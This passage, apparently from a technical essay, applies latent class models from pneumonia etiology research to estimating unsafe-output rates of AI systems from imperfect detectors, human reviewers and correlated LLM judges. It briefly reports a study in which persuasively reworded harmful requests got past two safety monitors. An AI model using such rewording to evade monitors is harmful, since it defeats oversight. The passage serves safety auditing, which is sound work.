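In this example, even unlimited swab data could only narrow pathogen A's share to between 50% and 70%. The lower limit corresponds to a perfectly sensitive test for A, and the upper limit to perfectly sensitive tests for B and C. Fifty lung samples alone would give a 95% interval of about 13 percentage points on either side of the true share. Combining swabs and lung samples gave a smaller region of plausible values than lung samples alone, and the region shrank further with more lung samples. In 200 simulated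 datasets, the nominal 95% regions contained the true shares slightly more than 95% of the time.

The model can also diagnose individual children. In the simulation, if all three of a child's tests are positive, the most probable cause is B, with a probability of 84% at the true parameter values, even though A causes far more cases. This is because false positives for B are rare, while the test for A is positive in 60% of children who don't have A in their lungs.

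The analysis of real data used preliminary results from one PERCH site, with 432 cases, 479 controls and 11 pathogens. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) was the leading cause, with a share of about 30%. The swab test found it in 25.1% of cases and 0.8% of controls, so its share would be 24.5% even if the test missed no infections. Its estimated share stayed between 29.4% and 30.0% under different priors. But the estimate for pneumococcus fell substantially with a flat prior on the sensitivity of blood culture, because the experts' range implied that the culture missed about 90% of these infections.

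The model attributed 16.7% of cases to rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, although its swab test was positive about equally often in cases and controls. Wu and colleagues believe this estimate may be too high. Children with RSV tended not to have rhinovirus, probably because the two viruses peak in different seasons. The model doesn't account for seasons, so it could fit this pattern only by treating rhinovirus as a more frequent competing cause.

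The final PERCH analysis used 1,769 cases with abnormal chest X-rays and 5,102 controls, all without HIV. It attributed 61.4% of the cases to viruses, including 31.1% to RSV alone (95% interval 28.4% to 34.2%), and 27.3% to bacteria. It used the extended model from *Nested Partially-Latent Class Models for Dependent Binary Data; Estimating Disease Etiology* (2015), which allows for some correlation between tests.

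Deloria Knoll and colleagues tested what happens when experts give the wrong range for a test's sensitivity. In 500 simulated studies, they set the true sensitivity of blood culture at 5% but gave the model a range of 10–20%. The estimated shares of the affected pathogens fell by about 21 percentage points in total, and some fell from 10% to about 4%. In another test, they widened a correct range of 5–25% to 1–50%. No estimated share moved by more than one percentage point, although some intervals became 5 to 6 points wider. Experts who are unsure of a sensitivity should therefore give a wide range.

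### Carrying the model over to an audit

No published audit of an AI system appears to have used Wu and colleagues' model. The audit formulas below follow from the flag-rate equation and the covariance formula, and do not appear in the pneumonia papers.

In an audit, the unlabelled traffic corresponds to the cases, known-safe outputs to the controls, and careful human review to the gold measurement. The main difference is that every case in PERCH has pneumonia, while most traffic is safe. The model therefore needs an additional class for safe traffic, which each detector flags at its false alarm rate. The PERCH model already has a class that behaves this way, called "none of the above", which covers pneumonia from pathogens that the researchers did not test for.

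If all unsafe outputs form a single class, the model is the two-class latent class model with the class of some outputs already known. The expectation-maximisation algorithm is the same except that it fixes w, the probability that an output is unsafe, at 0 for known-safe outputs and at 1 for known-unsafe ones, and updates it only for the others. Known-safe outputs from outside the traffic help estimate the false alarm rates but must not count in the average that gives θ, because they would pull it towards zero. A labelled subset drawn at random from the traffic does count in this average.

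**One detector.** Consider detector A from the invented system, and suppose that a very large stock of known-safe outputs has shown its false alarm rate to be 3%. Its flag rate is 4.74%, so the excess is

m_A = μ_A − f_A = θ(s_A − f_A) = 0.0174

A sensitivity of 1 gives an unsafe rate of 0.0174/0.97, or 1.8%, and a sensitivity of 0.5 gives 0.0174/0.47, or 3.7%. An auditor who believes that A catches at least half of the unsafe outputs can conclude that between 1.8% and 3.7% of the traffic is unsafe. The lower limit holds for any sensitivity, because sensitivity cannot exceed 1. There is no useful upper limit without an assumption about sensitivity, because the unsafe rate could be very high if A misses almost all unsafe outputs.

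**Two detectors.** Now add detector B, with a false alarm rate of 2%, a flag rate of 3.56% and an excess m_B of 0.0156. Two detectors give three free pattern frequencies, and with both false alarm rates known there are only three unknowns left: θ and the two sensitivities. For any two detectors j and k, each excess is θ times the detector's J, so their product is θ²J_jJ_k. Under conditional independence, the covariance c_jk is θ(1 − θ)J_jJ_k. Adding the two gives θJ_jJ_k, and therefore

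θ = m_j m_k / (c_jk + m_j m_k)

For A and B, the product of the excesses is 0.000271 and the covariance is 0.01330. Dividing the product by the sum of these two numbers gives θ = 0.000271/0.013572, or 2%. Dividing each excess by θ gives a J of 0.87 for A and 0.78 for B, and adding each detector's false alarm rate to its J gives sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80.

The formula works even if both detectors are worse than chance, because the known-safe outputs rule out the mirror solution. It fails if either detector's J is zero, because the numerator and denominator are then both zero.

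With a million outputs of traffic and 10,000 known-safe outputs, a large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.5%. Detector A alone gave 1.6% to 2.4% with the same number of safe labels, but it also needed 500 labelled unsafe outputs. Adding the second detector removes the need for those unsafe labels but requires assuming conditional independence.

The known-safe outputs allow a partial check of that assumption. If the false alarms of A and B are independent, about 6 in every 10,000 known-safe outputs should be flagged by both detectors. A much higher number would show that their false alarms tend to occur on the same outputs. Wu and colleagues made the same kind of check and found one common combination of bacteria in the controls that the model did not fit well. Known-safe outputs cannot be used to check whether the detectors also miss the same unsafe outputs.

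Some audits may have a **silver measurement**, a source that never raises a false alarm but misses most unsafe outputs, such as user complaints that investigators have confirmed. The two-detector formula then simplifies. The auditor estimates A's sensitivity as the share of confirmed complaints that A flagged, and divides the excess m_A by the difference between that sensitivity and f_A. If A flagged 90 of 100 confirmed complaints, the estimated unsafe rate is again 2%. However, users may mostly report blatant outputs, which are also easy for A to detect. If A flagged 98 of the 100 for this reason, the estimate would fall to 1.8%.

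### One detector for each kind of harm

Many safety systems have separate detectors for different harms, much as PERCH has separate tests for different pathogens, so the pneumonia study's identification problem comes back. Suppose the 2% of unsafe outputs in the invented example consists of 1% harassment and 1% encouragement of self-harm, with at most one kind of harm in each output, and A catches only the harassment and B only the self-harm. The excesses are now 0.0087 and 0.0078. The covariance is minus their product, so the denominator of the two-detector formula is zero. With real data, the denominator would be a small number that depends mostly on chance, and the formula could give almost any estimate.

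With K kinds of harm and one detector for each, the auditor has K excesses and 2K unknowns, so the model is K equations short. That is one more than in PERCH, because the shares of the harms don't sum to a known total. If both sensitivities lie between 0.5 and 1, harassment makes up 0.9% to 1.9% of the traffic and self-harm 0.8% to 1.6%, so the total is between 1.7% and 3.5%, a range that more traffic would not narrow.

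A second detector for each kind of harm would solve the problem, because the auditor could apply the two-detector formula to each pair separately. This still assumes, for example, that a harassment detector flags self-harm content no more often than safe content. Deloria Knoll and colleagues call the corresponding assumption essential in PERCH, where an infection must not raise the chance of finding other pathogens in the swab. The assumption seems doubtful for safety detectors, because hostile or distressing language can occur in several kinds of harm.

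### False alarms on known-safe outputs and in the traffic

All these calculations assume that a detector raises false alarms as often on the known-safe outputs as on the safe outputs in the traffic. The table shows the estimates for the invented system when the measured false alarm rates are too high or too low by the same proportion for both detectors. The column for A alone assumes that the auditor knows A's sensitivity.

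| False alarm rates on known-safe outputs, compared with the traffic | Estimate from A alone | Estimate from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter higher | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Equal | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| A quarter lower | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Half | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The two-detector estimate is more sensitive to this error because its formula multiplies the two excesses, and both are wrong. In the last row, it also underestimates the detectors' sensitivities as 0.57 and 0.45, when the true values are 0.90 and 0.80.

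The model assumes that each detector has the same false alarm rate on known-safe outputs as on other safe outputs, but an auditor can easily collect known-safe outputs that break this assumption. Responses to simple requests for recipes or translations are safe, but they may set off far fewer false alarms than ordinary traffic does. Outputs that a detector flagged and reviewers then cleared are also safe, but that detector's false alarm rate on them is 100%. A random sample of the traffic avoids both problems, although people have to label it.

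With a third detector, the auditor can test the assumption. Each pair of detectors gives its own estimate of θ, and the three estimates should agree. If the measured false alarm rates of A, B and C are all half the true rates, for example, the three estimates are 5.9%, 4.9% and 4.4%. The auditor can also solve for the false alarm rates from the unlabelled traffic, as in the previous section, and compare them with the measured rates. A clear difference means that the known-safe outputs do not resemble the safe traffic or that the detectors' errors are not independent.

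### Related methods that use a labelled subset

Several studies of language-model judges fit models of the same family, but they use labelled subsets instead of separate known-safe outputs. Shen and colleagues restrict a judge's error rates to plausible ranges and use what amounts to a partially-latent class model with one detector. In the likelihood, each labelled output contributes the joint probability of its true status and the judge's verdict, and each unlabelled output contributes only the probability of the verdict. They used the safety benchmark SafeRLHF to estimate how often Alpaca-7B produces unsafe responses. Fitting the class model separately for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. They also show that if the ranges are wrong, collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias.

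Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge, ten times each, whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. They fitted a latent class model with and without labels for 10% of the items. The labels reduced the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points where the judge was better than chance, and from 27.3 to 4.0 points where it was not. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that these figures are too favourable, because they chose the labelled items to have nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the full set. The labels did not improve the model's classification of individual answers as correct or incorrect.

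Their prevalences were 24% and 49%, so even a small labelled subset contained both kinds of answer. In the invented system, a random sample of 25 outputs would probably contain no unsafe ones. The auditor would then learn almost nothing about sensitivity from the sample, and would still need a second detector or a plausible range.

### Using continuous scores

Reducing a detector's score to a flag discards information, since a score of 0.99 is usually stronger evidence of harm than a score of 0.51. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scores. Its method, semi-supervised model evaluation, replaces each class's sensitivities or false alarm rates with a joint distribution of all the classifiers' scores.

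The method first converts each score p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and is easier to model than a number between 0 and 1. It then runs the expectation-maximisation algorithm, in which labelled items keep their true class and unlabelled items start with a class drawn at random according to their average score. In each round, the algorithm estimates the distribution of scores in each class with a kernel density estimate, a smoothed histogram in which every item counts in proportion to its probability of being in that class. It uses these distributions to update the unlabelled items' probabilities. The final share of each class estimates its prevalence, although Shanmugam and colleagues mainly use the fitted model to estimate the classifiers' accuracy.

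Tests of the method used 20, 50 or 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The data included social media comments that people had marked as toxic or not. Across all tasks, the method's estimates of the classifiers' performance had 5.1 times less error than estimates from the labelled items alone, and 2.4 times less than the next best method's estimates.

The method estimates the joint distribution of the scores in each class, so it does not have to assume conditional independence. But without that assumption or some other restriction, many ways of dividing the unlabelled scores into two classes fit equally well, so the estimate depends more on the labels and the starting point. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution, so it cannot use a separate stock of known-safe outputs.

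## When human reviewers also make mistakes

The calculations so far have treated human labels as correct. But most unsafe outputs have no gold standard, meaning a measurement as reliable as the lung samples in the pneumonia study. Reviewers miss harms, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise careful medical answer. They also raise false alarms, for example by marking a refusal as unsafe because the user's request was. And when they disagree about what "unsafe" means, a closer look at the output won't show who is right.

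### How often reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can agree on most outputs and still arrive at different unsafe rates. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 responses from seven language models. The reviewers agreed on 92.57% of the responses, but one marked 161 as harmful (15.3%) and the other marked 103 (9.8%). These figures imply that both marked 93 of the responses, or 54% of the 171 that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.664.

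Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*: reviewers misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or reviewers hold different values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and fitted simple rules to each person's labels. Some people made a clear mistake by judging the whole conversation when the task was to judge only the model's response. Others marked a response as unsafe if the model changed the subject instead of objecting to a harmful message. The safety experts who set the reference labels considered such responses safe, but the policy did not settle the question.

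Giving reviewers a written rule doesn't remove the disagreement. In *BabelSafe* (2026), reviewers saw the relevant safety rule beside each text, and 81.6% of their judgements matched the dataset's labels. The figure fell to 72.6% for model responses, which were deliberately placed near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A language model generated the labels, so some mismatches may be its errors.

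Specialists disagree too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate simulated conversations about suicide risk using a form with 30 specific items. All three clinicians assigned to a conversation gave the same rating 75% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for any number of reviewers, was 0.77. But the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All the clinicians worked for the company that developed the benchmark, so outsiders might agree less.

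Agreement was much lower in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align how they used them. Depending on the scale, only 9% to 30% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between the responses. On the scale for how clearly a response set out the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that another rated 4. Interviews showed that they disagreed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other accepted a suggestion to seek professional help.

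### How judges' agreement depends on the question

Language-model judges have the same problem, and its size depends on the criterion and the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges the same questions about 300 responses on regulated advice and automated decisions, and 56 responses to requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the English responses.

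| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it include warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does the model explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether advice was safe, yet alpha was slightly below zero. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they would often have agreed by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the same responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

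Agreement between judges and people also varies by category. In *IndicSafe* (2026), the kappa between GPT-4o and human reviewers was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. A single sensitivity for all harms is therefore an average that depends on the mix of harms in the test set.

### What happens if reviewers count as perfect

Suppose a reviewer in the invented system has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. The share of outputs that this reviewer labels unsafe is

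r = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0278

Out of 100,000 outputs, the reviewer correctly labels 1,800 as unsafe and wrongly labels 980 as unsafe, so 35% of the 2,780 "unsafe" labels are wrong. Detector A flags 90% of the truly unsafe outputs and 3% of the safe ones. If A and the reviewer err independently, these rates are the same whichever label the reviewer gave.

| True status | Reviewer's label | Outputs | Flagged by A |
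|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 980 | 29 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 200 | 180 |
| Safe | Safe | 97,020 | 2,911 |

A flagged 1,649 of the 2,780 outputs labelled unsafe, so an auditor who trusts the labels concludes that its sensitivity is 59%, when it is actually 90%. A's apparent false alarm rate is 3,091 out of 97,220, or 3.2%, close to the true 3%.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive the size of this error for medical tests in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. If the detector's errors are independent of the reviewer's, the detector's apparent sensitivity is too low by (1 − θ) f_R J_A / r, where f_R is the reviewer's false alarm rate. Here that is 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.87 / 0.0278, or 31 percentage points. The error would be zero if the reviewer never raised false alarms, even if the reviewer missed many harms.

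Using the apparent error rates to correct A's flag rate gives

(0.0474 − 0.0318) / (0.593 − 0.0318) = 0.0278

This estimate matches the share of outputs the reviewer would label unsafe, because the flag-rate equation also holds when the reviewer's labels replace the true classes. More labels and more traffic only bring the estimate closer to 2.78%.

The problem is much worse when unsafe outputs are rarer. If 47 outputs in 100,000 were unsafe, this reviewer would label 1.04% of all outputs unsafe, about 22 times the true rate, and 96% of those labels would be wrong.

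If the reviewer and A make the same mistakes, A looks better than it would if their errors were independent. If A flags half of the 980 safe outputs that the reviewer wrongly labels unsafe, and its overall error rates stay the same, its apparent sensitivity rises from 59% to 76%. If A flagged all 980 and missed exactly the 200 unsafe outputs that the reviewer missed, its apparent sensitivity would be 100%. The corrected unsafe rate is 2.78% in every case, because it doesn't depend on whether their errors are independent.

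Many evaluations measure apparent sensitivity, the share of cases flagged by human reviewers that a detector also flags. For example, Bentley and colleagues found that four language-model judges caught 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm. These figures equal the judges' true sensitivities only if the consensus is right.

### Treating the reviewer as another imperfect measurement

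One remedy is to have several people label each output. If three reviewers with the error rates above erred independently, their majority vote would label 1.97% of outputs unsafe, and only about 1.5% of those labels would be wrong. But a majority vote does not correct a misunderstanding that most of the reviewers share.

The other remedy is to include the reviewer in the latent class model as one more imperfect measurement, with an unknown sensitivity and false alarm rate. In the pneumonia study's terms, human review becomes a bronze standard instead of a gold one. The likelihood uses the joint probability of the label and the detectors' flags for outputs the reviewer has labelled, and the probability of the flags alone for the rest. Dawid and Skene modelled anaesthetists this way, and Walter and Irwig did the same for X-ray readers.

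If the reviewer, A and B err independently within each class, the three-detector formula applies to them directly. With enough reviewed outputs, it recovers the true unsafe rate of 2% and the reviewer's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.99. But the estimates are imprecise if the reviewed sample contains few unsafe outputs.

An auditor who has a plausible range for a reviewer's error rates can correct the reviewer's labels in the same way as a detector's flags. With the correct error rates, the estimated unsafe rate is (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 2%. But if the auditor knows only that the reviewer's false alarm rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the unsafe rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.5%, even if the auditor knows the sensitivity exactly. The auditor therefore needs to know specificity as precisely for human labels as for automatic ones.

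Some human labels may still count as silver, meaning they have no false alarms. These could include labels for severe harms that someone has confirmed with evidence beyond the text, such as by running malicious code or matching leaked personal data to a real person. The share of traffic with such labels is a lower limit on the unsafe rate. Like confirmed complaints, these labels give a detector's true sensitivity only if the detector's errors are independent of the confirmation process.

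That independence can fail badly, as it did with a COVID-19 test. In the study that supported its authorisation, the BinaxNOW antigen test missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) assumes, based on earlier research, that PCR has perfect specificity but only 90% sensitivity. Under that assumption, the antigen test's true miss rate was between 20% and 23.9%. The antigen test was rarely positive when PCR was negative, so it must also have missed most of the infections that PCR missed. A detector may likewise miss the subtle harms that nobody reports or confirms.

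### What the latent class actually measures

A more basic objection is that the latent class may not be the condition of interest. The model finds two groups that explain why the measurements agree, and the analyst then names one "diseased" or "unsafe". Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, argue that analysts estimate how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has clinically defined, so the accuracy is not well defined either. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they accept that the estimates are reasonable under conditional independence but conclude that they "clearly have no basis when it fails".

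Data from three hearing tests on 666 subjects, for whom a gold standard was also available, illustrate the danger. The latent class model put the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but the true figure was 42%. Among subjects positive on all three tests, it gave a 99% probability of impairment, when only 63% were impaired. It also greatly overestimated the tests' accuracy, putting the first test's sensitivity at 84% when it was 66%. The tests tended to make the same mistakes, and the model treated this agreement as evidence of impairment.

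The same thing could happen if every safety detector responded to offensive wording. In a variation on the invented example, suppose that 5% of outputs contain offensive wording and 2% are unsafe, and that half of the unsafe outputs are offensively worded. The detectors respond only to the wording, with the same sensitivities and false alarm rates they previously had for harm. Their errors are independent both among outputs with offensive wording and among those without it, so the three-detector formula gives an unsafe rate of exactly 5% instead of 2%. It also gives detector A a sensitivity of 90%, but A's true sensitivity is about 47%, because A catches 90% of the unsafe outputs that are offensively worded and only 3% of the other unsafe outputs.

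A fourth detector of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because every set of three detectors would give the same 5% estimate and the model would fit perfectly. Adding the human reviewer as an imperfect measurement would not correct it either. Among outputs with the same type of wording, offensive or not, the reviewer's labels are also independent of the detectors' flags, so the fitted class would still be offensively worded outputs. The reviewer labels only 940 of those 5,000 outputs unsafe, so the model would put the reviewer's sensitivity at 19%. Such a low figure for a careful reviewer should make the auditor question whether the class represents unsafe outputs before questioning the reviewer's accuracy.

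*Improving interpretation of latent class models for diagnostic tests* (Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating explicitly what each test measures and how that relates to the disease. The model can then have more than two classes. The paper's simulations show that ignoring the difference between what a test measures and the disease can bias estimates of accuracy and prevalence. In the example above, this approach would give wording and harm separate variables, making clear that the three detectors provide information about harm only through its association with wording.

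### How far a written definition helps

Defenders of latent class models can reply that the auditor can define the class instead of leaving that to the detectors. The auditor can write down what counts as unsafe, have reviewers apply that definition to a random sample, and send disputed cases to a senior panel for a final decision. These adjudicated cases tie the class to the harm the auditor wants to measure.

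In the offensive-wording example, 20 adjudicated unsafe outputs would be enough to reveal the problem, because A would flag about 9 of them, whereas the fitted model predicts 18. The auditor should make this comparison before pooling the labels with the unlabelled traffic. In a joint fit, a few hundred labels would have little influence beside a million unlabelled outputs, and the model's "unsafe" class could still track offensive wording rather than actual safety. If the observed and predicted counts disagree, the auditor can instead use the error rates measured on the adjudicated cases in the flag-rate equation.

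Adjudication works well for careless mistakes and for gaps in the policy that reviewers are willing to let a panel fill. When reviewers disagree about the definition, adjudication cannot show which one is right. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a choice between values. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists already had detailed written scales, and averaging their ratings produced a standard that none of them held.

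Each definition then has its own unsafe rate. If the two reviewers in the study by Mishra and colleagues applied different standards without error, 15.3% and 9.8% would both be correct. A latent class model would treat their differences as mistakes and estimate a single rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates of how often users show signs of mental distress may change materially as it refines its definitions, even if users' behaviour stays the same.

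An auditor can choose one definition of "unsafe" for the main estimate and report how the rate changes under others. This is easier if reviewers answer narrow questions, such as whether a response refuses the request or gives a crisis line to a user at risk. Reviewers can answer these without agreeing on what is unsafe, and the auditor can combine the answers according to each definition. Reviewers will still make errors, but the errors will be about what the output contains, which further review can check.

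## Detectors that make the same mistakes, and the error this causes

A latent class model that assumes conditional independence treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of unsafe outputs. But detectors also agree when they raise false alarms on the same safe outputs or miss the same unsafe ones, and the flags don't show why they agreed. When unsafe outputs are rare, shared false alarms usually distort the estimate far more than shared misses.

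### Why errors coincide

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, note that severe infections are often easier to detect than mild ones, so different tests tend to miss the same mild cases. Among people without the disease, a different parasite can cause false positives on several tests at once. Tests that work by the same mechanism are also likely to make the same mistakes.

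*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) sorts the errors of one safety classifier into recurring types. These include flagging harmless uses of alarming words, flagging an answer because of the user's prompt, and missing responses that first refuse and then comply. The classifier also missed subtle help with everyday harms such as property crime. Many of these outputs are probably hard for other classifiers to judge too.

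Language-model judges have further reasons to make the same mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same text, sometimes starting from the same base model, and auditors often give every judge the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a different kind of model and checked whether three language-model judges repeated them. The judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. One explanation the paper offers is that the criterion's wording points clearly to one answer, so every judge reaches that answer even where the human label differs.

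The largest study of shared errors covers general knowledge, not safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models that answered one set of 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among the 349 models that answered the other set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures were different.

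These percentages don't carry over to yes-or-no detectors. When two such detectors are both wrong about the same output, they always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often this happens.

### How many independent detectors a panel is worth

The correlation φ between two detectors' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the detectors always err together. For k detectors with equally variable errors and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance for a single detector. For n independent detectors, this factor would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of detectors:

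n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/φ and never passes it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6.

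All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Some of these items are ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people may not always be right. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

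Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. The latent class model of Dawid and Skene didn't help either, recovering the reference answer for 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote.

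*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation among ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. The judges picked the better of two responses, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The ten judges therefore give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one experiment, they reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs where a group of judges with a strong bias towards one answer position favoured the response that the new label made wrong. The majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An auditor therefore can't use a low correlation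 between votes as evidence that the errors are independent.

### Measurements on safety data

Hossain and colleagues also tested judges on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of human preferences between responses. The ten small judges were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones there. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were together equivalent to only 1.37, although they come from three companies and were more accurate than the small judges, at 71% on average against 63%. Adding five small judges to a group of six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.96 to 3.11.

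Errors in choosing between two responses can't be divided into false alarms and misses. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured misses separately, but for false statements rather than unsafe outputs. They altered a number or a name in true claims and asked three small models whether each claim was true. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independence would predict for numbers, and 18 times as often for names. When Zhou and Lin gave the models a trusted reference text, the unanimous misses disappeared, so the models had probably lacked the same facts.

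Purpose-built safety classifiers show signs of the same problem. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard all had their lowest F1 score on SafeRLHF, one of five test sets. This suggests a shared weakness, although errors in SafeRLHF's labels could also lower all four scores. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives more direct evidence. For each of three language models, it found several hundred harmful requests, reworded to sound persuasive, that the model answered and two different safety monitors both missed.

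Agreement between classifiers is easier to measure than shared errors, but it is weak evidence of them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but two accurate classifiers would agree this well even if they shared no mistakes. A latent class model needs the correlation of false alarms among safe outputs and the correlation of misses among unsafe ones, and none of these figures gives both for ordinary traffic.

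### What shared false alarms do to the estimate

In the invented system, suppose 1% of safe outputs trigger both A and B, instead of the 0.06% that independence would give. Each detector's error rates stay the same, and C remains independent of both. The correlation between A's and B's false alarms is then 0.39, the same as the average in Kohli's panel.

Out of 100,000 outputs, A and B now both flag 980 safe ones instead of 59. The covariance of their flags rises from 0.01330 to 0.02251, and the third moment T falls slightly, from 0.00881 to 0.00868. The covariances with C don't change. The ratio in the three-detector formula therefore drops from 47.0 to 27.0, so θ(1 − θ) = 1/(27.0 + 4) = 0.0323, which gives an estimated unsafe rate of 3.3% instead of 2%.

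The table shows the formula's result for every quantity. The last column is for a system in which B misses every unsafe output that A misses, and the false alarms are again independent.

| | True value | Estimate with shared false alarms | Estimate with shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity of A | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of B | 80% | 80% | 89% |
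| Sensitivity of C | 70% | 42% | 70% |
| False alarm rate of A | 3.0% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| False alarm rate of B | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| False alarm rate of C | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

With shared false alarms, the fitted "unsafe" class contains the 2,000 unsafe outputs and about 1,340 safe ones. A and B flag these safe outputs as often as they flag unsafe ones, but C flags only 1% of them. C therefore appears to miss most of the unsafe class, although it is right not to flag the safe outputs in it. An auditor who trusted the fit might discard C, the only detector whose errors are independent of the others'.

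All seven estimates are possible values and together reproduce the frequency of every flag pattern exactly. More traffic would only narrow the interval around 3.3%. A set of known-safe outputs would reveal the problem, because A and B would both flag about 100 in every 10,000 instead of the 6 expected from the estimates.

### Why shared misses matter less when unsafe outputs are rare

A short formula gives the size of both errors when C is independent of A and B. Let d be the probability that A and B err together within a class, minus the probability that independence would predict. Shared false alarms raise the estimate by

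(1 − θ) × d / (J_A J_B + d)

and shared misses lower it by

θ × d / (J_A J_B + d)

In the example, d is 0.01 − 0.0006 = 0.0094 for the false alarms, which raises the estimate by 1.3 percentage points. For the misses, A and B both miss 10% of unsafe outputs, instead of the 2% expected if their misses were independent, so d is 0.08. This dependence is much stronger, with a correlation of 0.67, but it lowers the estimate by only 0.2 points.

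The difference comes from the factors 1 − θ and θ. Mistakes on safe outputs matter more because there are many more of them, as with errors in specificity and sensitivity. In the next table, only the true unsafe rate changes.

| True unsafe rate | Estimate with shared false alarms | Estimate with shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.047% | 1.41% | 0.042% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 21.1% | 17.9% |
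| 50% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

The top row uses OpenAI's estimate of the harassment rate. At that rate, shared false alarms make unsafe traffic look 30 times as common as it is. When 50% of traffic is unsafe, shared misses are a larger problem than shared false alarms.

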